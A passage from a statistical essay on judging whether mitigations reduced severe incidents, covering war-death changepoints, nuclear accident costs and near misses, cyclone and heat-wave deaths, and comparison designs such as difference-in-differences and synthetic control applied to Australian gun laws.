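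Their result depended on dividing deaths by population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) found the same dependence with a Bayesian analysis of the same database. For each possible date of change, he estimated the probability that the share of wars above various sizes had fallen. Averaged over the sizes, this probability never exceeded 37% for raw deaths. For deaths per head, it passed 66%, his threshold for a likely decline, and was highest for a change in 1947. His method is cautious because it compares the earlier wars with a mix of earlier and later wars instead of with the later wars alone.

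Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because doing so assumes that everyone alive contributes equally to the violence of every war. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. He says there is little evidence that war deaths rise in proportion to population, and that dividing by a number that has grown so much will nearly always produce an apparent decline.

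World population grew from about 1.26 billion in 1850 to 6.07 billion in 2000, so a war that killed a million people would have killed 79 of every 100,000 people in 1850 and 16 in 2000. If the distribution of total deaths per war stayed the same, with a tail index of 0.53, this growth would make wars above any fixed death rate per head about 2.3 times rarer.

Dividing by population is useful because it measures the risk to a person. Countries report murders per 100,000 people for the same reason. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that India's murder rate in 2018 was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's, although India had more than 12 times as many murders. The total is also useful, because it measures how many people were killed.

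The same is true for war. Both sides of the dispute accept that a randomly chosen person's chance of dying in battle can fall while the process that generates wars stays the same. Someone who wants to know whether life has become safer should divide battle deaths by population. But this can credit the United Nations or nuclear deterrence with a decline that came from population growth, so it should not be used to test whether either has made large wars less likely without evidence that larger populations cause deadlier wars.

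### Letting the data choose the date

Other researchers searched for a changepoint instead of assuming 1945. In a 2018 post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort looked for one in the 51 wars in Clauset's data with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the level above which war sizes follow a power law. He found the clearest split in February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The tail index was about 0.45 for the 37 wars before that date and 0.93 for the 14 after, so the tail seemed to have become much thinner.

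Hjort calculated the ratio of the two groups' average log severities, which was 2.06. If the index had not changed, this ratio would follow an F distribution with $2n_1$ and $2n_2$ degrees of freedom, here 74 and 28. Hjort reported a P-value of 0.007, but these figures give about 0.02 for a one-sided test. Reversing the degrees of freedom gives 0.007, which may explain the difference.

Neither P-value accounts for the search that found the date. Hjort also ran a general check for any change, which found nothing significant, and a version designed to detect changepoints, which gave a P-value of 0.06. These results are a fairer summary of the evidence. By the formula above, groups of 37 and 14 wars give 80% power only if the index changes by a factor of about 2.4 or more.

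The choice of date also matters a great deal here. When Spagat and van Weezel fitted power laws to data from before and after 1945 in the same database, they got practically identical indices, 0.54 and 0.55.

An analyst can allow for having searched for the best split by shuffling the severities into a random order thousands of times, finding the best split in each shuffled record, and checking how often it looks at least as strong as the best split in the real record.

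In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled all 95 wars instead of only the tail, and found that 1950 was the most likely changepoint. Using every war adds data, but a shift among ordinary wars can then produce a changepoint even if the largest wars are as likely as ever. Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess, but that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

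### Methods that invent changepoints

Most changepoint methods divide a record into segments and choose the division with the lowest total of

$$\text{misfit within the segments}+\text{penalty}\times\text{number of changepoints}.$$

Adding a changepoint nearly always improves the fit, so the penalty for adding one has to be large enough to keep the method from fitting chance variation. Heavy tails make this difficult because one enormous event can look like a change in the average if the method assumes a normal distribution.

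In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) tested how badly this goes wrong by simulating 1,000 records of 600 events each, in which the tail index rose from 1.05 to 1.55 exactly halfway through. By the formula above, about 100 events on each side of the change should be enough to detect a change of that size at a known date, and these records had 300 on each side. Most methods still failed to find exactly one change.

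| Method | Detected changepoints at exactly the right event | Detected changepoints within 8 events |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a normal distribution, with a weak penalty | 0% | 1% |
| Assumes an exponential distribution, with a stricter penalty (mBIC) | 1% | 9% |
| Makes no assumption about the distribution, with the mBIC penalty | 2% | 18% |
| Makes no assumption about the distribution, and tries a range of penalties (CROPS) | 4% | 32% |

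The method in the first row often reported more than ten changepoints. Two common penalties, AIC and BIC, also produced too many, even without an assumption about the distribution. CROPS performed best, but about two-thirds of the changepoints it found were more than eight events (roughly three years in the historical record) from the true one.

CROPS also has a serious weakness. It reported many changepoints when the simulated record contained none, because the usual way of choosing among its results can't return zero. The mBIC penalty usually gave the right answer in those cases, so Fagan and colleagues ran both methods and trusted a changepoint only if both found it.

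In the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, they found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second. Dividing by population made the results less consistent and added possible changes in 1883 and 1994. In the Gleditsch database, they also found possible changes around 1840 and in the mid-1930s. As a check, they analysed wars between non-state groups and found no changepoint.

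Two changes, around 1910 and 1950, are consistent with both an unusually violent period that ended and a lasting decline. The analysis used the order of the wars but not the time between them, so it cannot show whether wars became less frequent.

### A different list of wars

Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel later tested the frequency of wars directly, using Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with roughly 500 or more battlefield deaths each. They argue that Correlates of War makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful, because its list of interstate wars before 1920 includes only countries that Britain and France recognised. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They also cite evidence that Correlates of War overstates battle deaths in the Iran–Iraq War, which it ranks as the third-largest war in the record, by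 a factor of at least two.

They calculated the rate of wars from 1800 to 1950, multiplied it by the 61 years from 1951 to 2011, and compared the result with the number of wars that occurred. The last row below shows the same calculation for their counts of the largest wars.

| Wars included | Number the old rate would produce in 1951–2011 | Actual number | Chance of so few at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
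| All | 82 | 49 | Below 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 deaths (the median) | 40 | 28 | About 3% |
| More than 100,000 deaths | 4 | 4 | About 60% |

This is strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but not that the largest ones did. The typical war killed slightly more soldiers after 1950 than before, in raw numbers. The pattern resembles the effect of a mitigation that prevents small incidents but does not affect the tail, although four wars are far too few to be sure.

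The test had little power for large wars. Spagat and colleagues calculated that even for wars above the median size, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the rate. Dividing deaths by population extended the evidence of a decline to wars with the equivalent of about 200,000 deaths today.

The 1950 date warrants some caution because earlier studies had already identified it from overlapping data. Spagat and colleagues support it with historical evidence that the major powers learned from the Korean War to limit their conflicts. That is better than relying on the statistics alone, but historians also knew what happened afterwards.

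### Undetected effects and unidentified causes

The large-war counts show how little a non-significant result can rule out. There were 19 large wars in 117 years, then 5 in the next 64, so the rate fell by about half. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from an 86% fall to a 33% rise. On these counts alone, large wars could have become seven times rarer, though Clauset concludes that any change in the process behind wars can't have been dramatic.

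Stable totals can also hide real changes that offset each other. Clauset notes that war may have become less likely in Europe while becoming more likely in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A policy that worked in Europe would then not show up in the world total.

Analysts who find no significant change should therefore report the interval, so that readers can check whether it includes the smallest effect that matters.

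Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from 1945, NATO was founded in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. The best changepoint method in the simulations usually missed the true date by more than three years' worth of wars, and estimates of when the long peace began range from 1945 to 1965, so the estimated date can't distinguish between these possible causes.

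The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that better medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds, so battle deaths can fall even if the fighting is just as intense. Some wars would also fall below the 1,000-death minimum and disappear from the record. Spagat and colleagues reply that lives saved by medicine still count as lives saved. That is reasonable if the question is how many people die in wars, but it doesn't support the claim that diplomacy or deterrence prevented the deaths.

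## Allowing for changes in hazard and exposure: nuclear accidents and natural disasters

Even a clear change in the record of severe incidents may be unrelated to the mitigation. Exposure may have fallen, for example because a country closed half its reactors, or the hazards may have been weaker. If no strong cyclone hits a coast for 20 years, few people there will die in cyclones, whether or not the government has built shelters.

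*Hazard* is the strength of the threat itself, such as the wind speed of a cyclone or the temperature in a heat wave. For natural disasters, exposure is the number of people or the value of the property in the hazard's path. A fair comparison holds both constant, usually by calculating the ratio

$$R=\frac{\text{harm that occurred}}{\text{harm that the old relationship predicts at the new hazard and exposure}}.$$

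An $R$ of 0.4 means 60% less harm than expected. For nuclear accidents, the simplest prediction is the old accident rate per reactor-year times the number of reactor-years since. For a heat wave, the prediction requires a model of how deaths used to rise with temperature.

### Two studies of nuclear accidents

Two studies co-authored by Didier Sornette disagree about how nuclear accidents changed after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The 2012 study by Sornette and colleagues found fewer incidents but no change in the distribution of their costs, whereas the 2015 study by Wheatley and colleagues found that the cost distribution had changed a great deal.

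| | Sornette and colleagues (2012) | Wheatley and colleagues (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 99 | 174 |
| Costs included | Property damage and lost production | Also clean-up, evacuation, fines, legal claims and deaths |
| Smallest loss in the comparison | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Where they split the record | March 1979 and April 1986 | 1980 |
| Change in the cost distribution | None detected | Lower median, heavier tail |

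The studies agree about frequency once we account for exposure. Sornette and colleagues give rates of 3.6 incidents a year between the two disasters and slightly more than 2 a year after Chernobyl, a fall of about 40%, although they wrote that the fall was roughly 70%. The average number of reactors worldwide rose from roughly 300 between the disasters to 430 afterwards, so the fall per reactor was nearer 60%. Wheatley and colleagues fitted separate trends before and after Chernobyl, and their estimates imply a drop of about 58% per reactor at that point.

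Incident rates per calendar year are even more misleading for the earlier period. Sornette and colleagues counted 0.55 incidents a year before Three Mile Island, so incidents seem to have become more than six times as common after it. Much of that increase occurred because more reactors had been built.

The disagreement about costs is harder to resolve. Wheatley and colleagues compared 44 losses above $20 million from before 1980 with 59 later ones. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million. The earlier losses had a roughly exponential tail, while the later ones followed a power law with an index of about 0.55, low enough to make the mean infinite. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether both groups came from the same distribution gave a P-value of 0.015.

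Sornette and colleagues may have found no such change partly because they had very few early incidents. At a rate of 0.55 incidents a year, their record contains only about a dozen from before Three Mile Island. By the formula in the previous section, a dozen tail events before the accident give 80% power only if the index changes by a factor of 2.2 or more, however many events came after it. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the distribution stayed the same.

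The P-value of 0.015 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wheatley and colleagues saw an apparent change around 1980 in a plot of the data before testing for one, so the P-value does not account for the choice of date. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, where the two groups differed by about 30 percentage points, so it is much better evidence that the typical accident became cheaper than that the tail became heavier.

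Better reporting could explain part of the fall in the median, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge. About 14 of the 59 later accidents were above the old median of $283 million, according to their fitted curve. If neither the true distribution nor the reporting had changed, about 14 should also have been below it, but about 45 were. To explain the whole fall, better reporting would have to account for about 30 of the 59 accidents. That is a lot for accidents costing at least $20 million, although Soviet secrecy could have kept some early ones out of the record.

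### Accident rates per reactor-year

Counting accidents above a fixed cost avoids most of the reporting problem, and dividing the count by reactor-years allows for the growth of the industry. The regional figures in Wheatley and colleagues' study add up to about 13,900 reactor-years from 1980 to 2014. Reactors worldwide had accumulated roughly 2,000 before 1980.

| Cost of the accident | Before 1980 | Per 1,000 reactor-years | 1980–2014 | Per 1,000 reactor-years |
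|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million or more | 44 | 22 | 59 | 4.2 |
| $283 million or more | 22 | 11 | About 14 | 1.0 |
| $1.3 billion or more | 11 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| $10 billion or more | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, concluded that accidents had become less frequent but more costly. In the table, however, accidents above $20 million became about 5 times rarer per reactor-year, and those above $1.3 billion about 19 times rarer. A mitigation that stops accidents from escalating should produce this pattern, in which the reduction grows with severity.

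Only the last row shows an increase, and it depends on three accidents: Fukushima, Chernobyl, and a 1995 sodium leak at Tsuruga in Japan. At the later rate, the 2,000 reactor-years before 1980 would have produced 0.43 accidents of that size on average, with a 65% chance of none. The earlier record is too short to show that such accidents were less likely then.

But reactor-years are the wrong measure of exposure for many of the early accidents. Of the 11 that cost at least $1.3 billion, five happened at Sellafield, a British site that reprocessed fuel and made material for weapons. Two more happened at the weapons sites of Rocky Flats and Kyshtym, and one at an experimental reactor in Idaho. Only three happened at commercial power stations: Beloyarsk, Jaslovske Bohunice and Three Mile Island. Three of the four later accidents were also at commercial power stations, so the rate per reactor-year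 at these stations fell by a factor of 7, compared with 19 for all sites.

If the rate had never changed, the chance of three or more of those six accidents falling before 1980 would be about 3%. However, that cutoff was chosen because of Three Mile Island, so the earlier period was certain to contain at least one severe accident. The usual correction is to leave out the event that set the date. The chance then rises to about 12%, which is not strong evidence of an improvement.

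Measuring exposure in reactor-years also treats all reactors as equally dangerous. The global fleet's growth slowed around 1990, so fewer reactors were in their first years of operation, when faults in design and construction tend to appear. The accident rate could have fallen for that reason, even without new safety rules.

Reporting differs between regions too. Between 1980 and 2014, North America had 7.4 accidents costing more than $20 million per 1,000 reactor-years, and Western Europe had 2.5. A later study of near misses, described below, found that the risk of serious reactor damage in the United States was similar to that in Canada and several northern and western European countries. The gap in costly accidents may therefore reflect more open records in North America, or higher costs there for the same kind of fault.

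### How later databases changed the tail

Researchers have since revised the costs of the largest accidents so much that the 2015 comparison no longer holds in its original form. The 2016 figures below come from Hakner's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, and the 2018 figures come from the *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues.

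| Accident | 2015 estimate | 2016 estimate | 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | Not among the 15 costliest | Not among the 15 costliest | $32–54 billion |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | $110–225 billion |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32 billion | $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |

With the 2016 costs, the period before 1980 has one accident above $10 billion instead of none, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 reactor-years compared with 0.2 later. The 2016 list of the 15 costliest accidents also omits Rocky Flats, Kyshtym, the Idaho reactor and the two Sellafield accidents of 1955, which reduces the number of early accidents above $1.3 billion from 11 to 6. The 2017 journal version by Wheatley and colleagues still reported a cheaper median accident and a very heavy tail after Three Mile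 Island, but with these revisions it is hard to argue that the largest accidents became more likely.

Another problem with the 2018 estimates is that $100–200 billion of the $110–225 billion for Three Mile Island is the cost of safety improvements that regulators required afterwards. Including the cost of a mitigation in the severity of the accident that prompted it makes the "before" period look worse and the mitigation look more effective. An expensive reform would look better than a cheap one that worked equally well. Wheatley and colleagues note an argument for excluding these costs, and anyone evaluating the reforms should do so. This leaves a cost of about $10–25 billion for Three Mile Island.

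The newer database covers 870 events at civilian facilities and relies on official sources for more than 90% of them. Its creators consider it much better than the earlier ones. The later *ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* covers 1,250 events. A new comparison of costs before and after 1980 should use these databases, separate civilian from military sites, and apply the same cost categories to every accident.

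### Did the reforms after Three Mile Island work?

The reforms included realistic control-room simulators for each plant, new emergency instructions, and models for finding weaknesses. They should mainly have stopped faults from turning into reactor damage. The most direct test would be to count accidents that damaged a reactor core, but commercial power stations have had only three in about 15,000 reactor-years, counting the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident. At that rate, reactors would have to run for another 15,000 reactor-years without such an accident before its absence became statistically surprising, which would take today's reactors about 35 years.

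Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used near misses instead. For each one, engineers estimate the probability $p_i$ that it would have damaged the core, given what had already gone wrong. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years $T$ gives an estimate of how often core damage should happen:

$$\text{core damage rate}\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i.$$

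Ten near misses that each had a 1% chance of causing core damage therefore count as a tenth of an accident. Counting near misses this way uses much more of the record than counting only actual accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues say that the accident rate at American reactors fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and they credit the action plan of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Their summary figures imply a smaller fall. If Three Mile Island itself is excluded, the estimated rate drops from about 1 in 1,000 reactor-years before 1980 to about 1 in 17,000 afterwards, a 17-fold reduction. Counting it as a full accident makes the reduction about 36-fold.

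Even a 17-fold fall is much stronger evidence for the reforms than the cost data provide. It concerns the country that introduced them, the outcome they were meant to prevent, and the right period. But people collected the earlier and later near misses differently. The NRC set up its programme for analysing them in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The American data in the 2018 study contain 245 near misses in the two lowest severity categories, all from 1980 or later. Leaving out minor early events would make the early risk look too low, so it can't explain the fall, but changes in how engineers estimated the probabilities might explain some of it.

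The probabilities also come from models that can omit some of the ways an accident could happen. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the significant near misses in the US between 2000 and 2010. A fall in the calculated risk may therefore partly mean that plants became safer against the accidents engineers had thought of. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* publishes a database of every near miss it has identified, so other researchers can check how much the result depends on a few of them.

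The timing of the worldwide fall in costly accidents fits the reforms less well. In the 2015 study, a model with a break at Chernobyl fitted the accident rate better than one with a steady decline, and there was no significant trend before or after the break. If the reforms after Three Mile Island had quickly reduced costly accidents worldwide, the rate should have started to fall several years earlier. The reforms may have been slow to install, but the later fall could also be due to the response to Chernobyl or the slowdown in reactor building.

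Chernobyl and Fukushima are also poor tests of the American reforms. The Chernobyl reactor had design weaknesses that modern reactors don't have, and an extreme tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95% of the risk from operating reactors to external factors. If that is right, a few decades without a disaster could be mostly due to a lack of large earthquakes and floods near reactors. Dividing by reactor-years doesn't correct for this.

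### Choosing the right measure of hazard

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres to the south, but Daini avoided core damage. Wheatley and colleagues credit outstanding work by its staff, but also luck, because one external power line survived and allowed the staff to keep control. The wave was also lower at Daini, which shows that two plants in the same disaster can face quite different hazards.

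It can even be unclear how to measure the hazard. Wheatley and Sornette point out that Fukushima cost about 60 times as much as Three Mile Island although it scored slightly lower on a scale of radiation released. They suggest there was less property near Three Mile Island. But Sornette and colleagues describe the release at Three Mile Island as small. It was mostly gases that dispersed quickly, whereas the caesium from Fukushima contaminated land for years. Adjusting for total radioactivity would make Three Mile Island look like a great success for emergency planning, when the main difference was what the reactor released.

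An analyst should therefore adjust for the part of the hazard that does the damage, and measure it before the mitigation could have affected it. Safety measures at a nuclear plant don't change the height of a tsunami, but a good containment building reduces the amount of radiation released, so comparing accidents with equal releases would hide the building's benefit.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh is the best-known case of falling deaths from storms of similar strength. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, credit early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans and coastal embankments for a more than hundredfold fall in deaths over about 40 years. The comparison is mostly between three cyclones, each with a maximum wind speed of about 225 kilometres an hour according to Bangladeshi records.

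| Cyclone | Deaths | Cyclone shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | Very few |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 138,000 | A few hundred |
| Sidr, 2007 | About 3,400 to 4,200 | Several thousand |

Deaths fell by a factor of at least 30 between the last two storms, even though the country's population had grown by about a third. Chance variation can't explain a difference of that size, but differences between the storms could explain part of it. Most victims of these cyclones drown in the storm surge, the seawater that the wind pushes ashore, and two cyclones with the same wind speed can produce very different surges.

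Paul (2009) compared the storms of 1991 and 2007 in *Why relatively fewer people died?* He agreed that warnings and evacuation had saved many lives, but also pointed to the duration of the storm and its surge, the time and place of landfall, the coastal vegetation and the embankments. Sidr, the 2007 storm, came ashore near the Sundarbans, a huge mangrove forest where few people live, while the 1991 cyclone hit the crowded coast around Chittagong. Matching storms by wind speed doesn't control for any of these differences. It also can't separate the effect of shelters from the effects of better roads, sturdier houses and more radios.

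Comparing people within a single storm gets closer to the effect of shelter because it doesn't depend on two storms being alike. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern, Sniezek and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey covering 1,123 people. Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who reached one survived. This supports the idea that sturdy buildings save lives.

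But people who reached a sturdy building may have lived closer to one, lived on higher ground, or been better able to walk there. The survey also did not use a random sample, and it missed households in which everyone died. The 22% figure is therefore not a precise estimate of the lives that a new shelter would save.

### The French heat wave of 2006

Heat waves allow a more precise adjustment because there are daily records of both temperatures and deaths. The heat wave of August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France. The government then introduced a warning system and measures to protect vulnerable people, and another severe heat wave tested them in July 2006.

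Fouillet, Rey and colleagues (2008) evaluated the result in *Has the impact of heat waves on mortality changed in France since the European heat wave of summer 2003?* They took daily deaths and temperatures from the summers of 1975 to 2003 and fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to describe how deaths rose with heat. They then entered the temperatures of 2006. If people had remained as vulnerable as before, the model predicted 6,452 extra deaths between 11 and 28 July. About 2,065 occurred, so

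$$R=\frac{2065}{6452}\approx0.32.$$

About 4,400 fewer people died than predicted, a reduction of 68%. A simple comparison with 2003 would have given a fall of about 86%, because it would have combined the effect of the milder weather with that of the government's actions.

The main uncertainty is whether the old relationship would have held in 2006. Most of the model's information about extreme heat comes from 2003. That disaster happened in August, when many French doctors and families are on holiday, so it may have been unusually deadly for its temperatures. If so, the model would predict too many deaths for a heat wave in July. But the prediction would have to be about three times too high to explain the whole gap. Even if it were twice too high, deaths would still have been 36% below the corrected figure.

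This is good evidence that people in France became less vulnerable to heat, but weaker evidence that the warning system was responsible. People remembered 2003, and many would have checked on elderly relatives or bought a fan without any government programme. Fouillet and colleagues list both greater awareness and the official measures as possible explanations. We also can't tell from one heat wave whether the improvement will last once memories fade.

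### Pairs of floods and droughts

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to many places in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*. They collected 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The two events in each pair hit the same area, on average 16 years apart. Comparing events in the same area rules out differences caused by things that stay fixed, such as the shape of a river valley.

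The two events in a pair rarely had the same strength or exposed the same number of people. The researchers therefore rated how hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the quality of risk management had changed between them, on a scale from a large decrease to a large increase. They then examined which of these changes accompanied changes in harm.

Better risk management generally went with less harm. But when the second event was much more hazardous than anything the area had experienced before, it almost always did more harm than the first. Engineers design levees and reservoirs for floods and droughts up to a certain size, and a larger event can overwhelm them. The two exceptions were Barcelona and the Danube basin in Austria and Germany, where harm fell even though the second flood was more severe. Kreibich and colleagues attribute both to better governance and large investments in several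 kinds of protection at once.

Unprecedented events matter most in studying severity distributions. A levee that holds back every flood up to 5 metres can eliminate moderate flood damage but do very little against a 7-metre flood. An analyst who measured $R$ only during floods of up to 5 metres would find an excellent result that didn't apply to the tail. Analysts should therefore report results separately for events within and beyond the mitigation's design limit.

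The paired design leaves several things uncontrolled. Places usually improve their defences after an especially damaging event, which makes the improvements look more effective than they are. Adjusting for hazard removes only part of this bias, because the first event may also have been damaging through bad luck, such as a levee breaking next to a town. Many other things change in 16 years, including wealth, forecasting and building standards. The ratings also involve judgement, and experts who know that the second flood did less damage may be more likely to rate the area as better prepared. Finally, researchers could include only pairs with enough information, so the 45 pairs are not a random sample of the world's floods and droughts.

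Adjusting for exposure can also hide harm that a mitigation causes. If a new levee encourages people to build on the land behind it, a later flood may destroy many more homes. Dividing the damage by the number of homes would make the levee look successful even if total losses had risen. Adjustment can also hide the benefit of a rule that works by reducing exposure. If a ban on building in a flood plain reduces damage by limiting the number of homes there, dividing by the remaining homes would remove that benefit. Analysts should report total harm as well as harm per unit of exposure, and adjust only for changes in exposure that would have happened without the mitigation.

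## Comparison cases: what would have happened without the mitigation

Adjusting for hazard and exposure still leaves other explanations for a fall in harm. After the 2003 heat wave, French families may have taken better care of elderly relatives whatever the government did. A neighbouring country that suffered as badly but set up no warning system would help to separate the effect of this care from the effect of the warning system, because its families would remember the heat wave too.

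Comparison cases matter most when a mitigation follows a disaster, because the timing alone then makes it look effective.

### When a disaster prompts the mitigation

Suppose a country has $m$ incidents before a new safety rule and $n$ after it, and the rule does nothing, so all the severities come from one unchanged distribution. Every incident is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest came before the rule is

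$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

If a rule is useless, and there were 100 incidents before it and 50 after, the worst of the 150 still has a two-thirds chance of having happened before the rule. In that case, the statement "we have had nothing as bad since" would be true.

Incident rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose disasters happen at random, once every ten years on average, and the government passes a law the day after one. The ten years before the law contain that disaster plus an average of one other, while the ten years after it contain an average of one. The rate seems to have halved, although the underlying risk has not changed. This is *regression to the mean*, in which ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones because the extreme ones were partly bad luck.

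As with Three Mile Island, the triggering disaster set the date, so the analyst should leave it out. That gives the correct average of one disaster on each side of the law. But leaving it out isn't enough if politicians respond to clusters. If they act only when a disaster comes within two years of another, the ten years before the law still contain about 1.9 disasters on average, not counting the trigger.

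Removing the disaster that triggered the intervention also biases the estimated tail of the severity distribution. If a government acts as soon as one disaster kills at least 30 people, every earlier disaster killed fewer than 30, so the remaining record makes the pre-intervention tail look too thin. Keeping the triggering disaster tends to make the tail look too heavy, so it is best to report the fits with and without it.

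### Continuing the old trend

An *interrupted time series* uses the treated place's own past as the comparison. The analyst fits a trend to the years before the mitigation, extends it, and measures how far the later years depart from it. A common version is

$$\ln(\text{rate}_t)=b_0+b_1t+b_2D_t+b_3D_t(t-t_0),$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the mitigation and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 after it. A sudden drop shows up in $b_2$ and a change in the slope in $b_3$. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important changed at about the same time.

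Australia's gun laws show why the earlier trend matters. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The federal and state governments then made the National Firearms Agreement, which banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns, bought back about 660,000 guns, and tightened licensing, registration and storage rules. *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away*, a 2021 review by Ramchand and Saunders for the research organisation RAND, reports that firearm homicides outside mass shootings fell from 0.40 per 100,000 people in 1996 to 0.15 in 2013, a drop of about 62%. But the rate had already been falling by about 3.6% a year, from 0.75 in 1979. At that pace it would have reached 0.21 by 2013, so the actual rate was about 30% below the trend. A 2016 study by Chapman, Alpers and Jones analysed the rates for every year and found that the faster decline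 was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06).

Comparing averages across periods ignores the trend. McPhedran and Baker (2008), in *Enhancing Evidence-Based Policy*, criticise Tasmania's auditor-general for averaging the share of suicides that involved guns over three periods with successively stricter laws. The average fell from each period to the next, but any steady decline would produce the same pattern without the stricter laws.

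The analyst also has to decide how the effect is likely to change over time. RAND's *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* advises against models in which a policy's effect keeps growing forever. Ramchand and Saunders argue that a one-off buyback should lower the level of firearm suicide, but that there is no obvious reason to expect a permanently steeper decline.

### Subtracting the change elsewhere

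*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in the treated place with the change in an untreated one. Suppose a state has 10 severe incidents before a new law and 6 in an equally long period after it, while its neighbour, which has no such law, goes from 20 to 16. Both states had four fewer incidents, so the difference between the two changes is zero. In proportional terms, though, the first state's count fell to 60% of its old level and the neighbour's to 80%. The law then appears to have prevented a quarter of the incidents:

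$$\frac{6/10}{16/20}=0.75.$$

The method assumes that without the law the two places would have changed in parallel. As the example shows, this could mean by the same number of incidents or by the same proportion. Assuming the same proportion usually suits incident counts better, because a general improvement in safety should prevent more incidents in a larger place.

A comparison case adds its own random variation. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is $\sqrt{1/10+1/6+1/20+1/16}\approx0.62$, so the 95% interval runs from a 78% reduction to a 2.5-fold increase. Even a neighbour with thousands of incidents would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the treated state's counts of 10 and 6.

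The method also doesn't remove regression to the mean. If the treated place has just had a disaster and the comparison place hasn't, only the treated place can be expected to improve by chance. The analyst should exclude the disaster that prompted the intervention or find a comparison place that had a similar disaster and did nothing.

The Australian state of Victoria tightened its gun laws in 1988, eight years before the national agreement. In a 2004 study, Ozanne-Smith and colleagues used the other states as the comparison for Victoria's reform, then used Victoria as the comparison for the other states after 1996. They found significant differences in the trends for firearm suicide but not for firearm homicide. McPhedran and Baker object that the other states differed so much from one another that their combined record may be a poor comparison for Victoria, and that Victoria also introduced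 better suicide-prevention programmes in the late 1980s.

### Building a comparison from several places

A country may have no close match, but a mixture of countries may resemble it. *Synthetic control* works as follows:

1. List the places that did not adopt the mitigation.
2. Give each a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average follows the treated place as closely as possible before the mitigation.
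3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for the later years.
4. Treat the gap between the treated place and this average as the estimated effect.

The assumption is that a mixture of comparison cases that matched the treated case before the mitigation would have kept matching it without the mitigation. Ramchand and Saunders describe a 2020 study in which Bartos and colleagues built a synthetic Australia from 28 countries. After the 1996 gun reforms, Australia's homicide rate was 25% lower than the synthetic one, but the two diverged most in 2002, when Australia agreed to new restrictions on handguns. The study found no effect on total suicides.

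Synthetic control is poorly suited to very rare disasters. If most years contain none, the method chooses weights that match random gaps in the record, so a good fit before the mitigation is weak evidence of what would have happened later without it.

### Choosing the comparison first

Anyone who picks a comparison country after seeing its record can reach almost any verdict on Australia's law. New Zealand went more than 20 years without a mass shooting after February 1997 while still allowing many of the guns Australia had banned, which makes the ban look unnecessary. In the United States, *Public Mass Shootings* finds an upward trend from 1966 to 2022, which makes Australia's law look like a great success. Canada falls in between, as *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* finds that mass homicides there declined gradually from 1974 to 2020, mostly without a detectable change after new laws.

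Analysts should write down the rules for choosing comparison places while looking only at data from before the mitigation. They should list every place that qualifies, explain each exclusion, and publish the result for every place on the list. RAND advises controlling for factors that affect both the outcome and a government's decision to adopt a policy, as long as the policy can't have changed those factors.

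The US federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years. If the ban worked, shootings should have become rarer when it began and more common when it ended. *Public Mass Shootings* reports this pattern and estimates that the ban prevented about five public mass shootings. Regression to the mean could explain a decrease after a ban begins, but it gives no reason to expect an increase when the ban expires.

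### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same method to cases where the mitigation can't have had an effect. If the method still detects an effect, its result for the real mitigation is less trustworthy.

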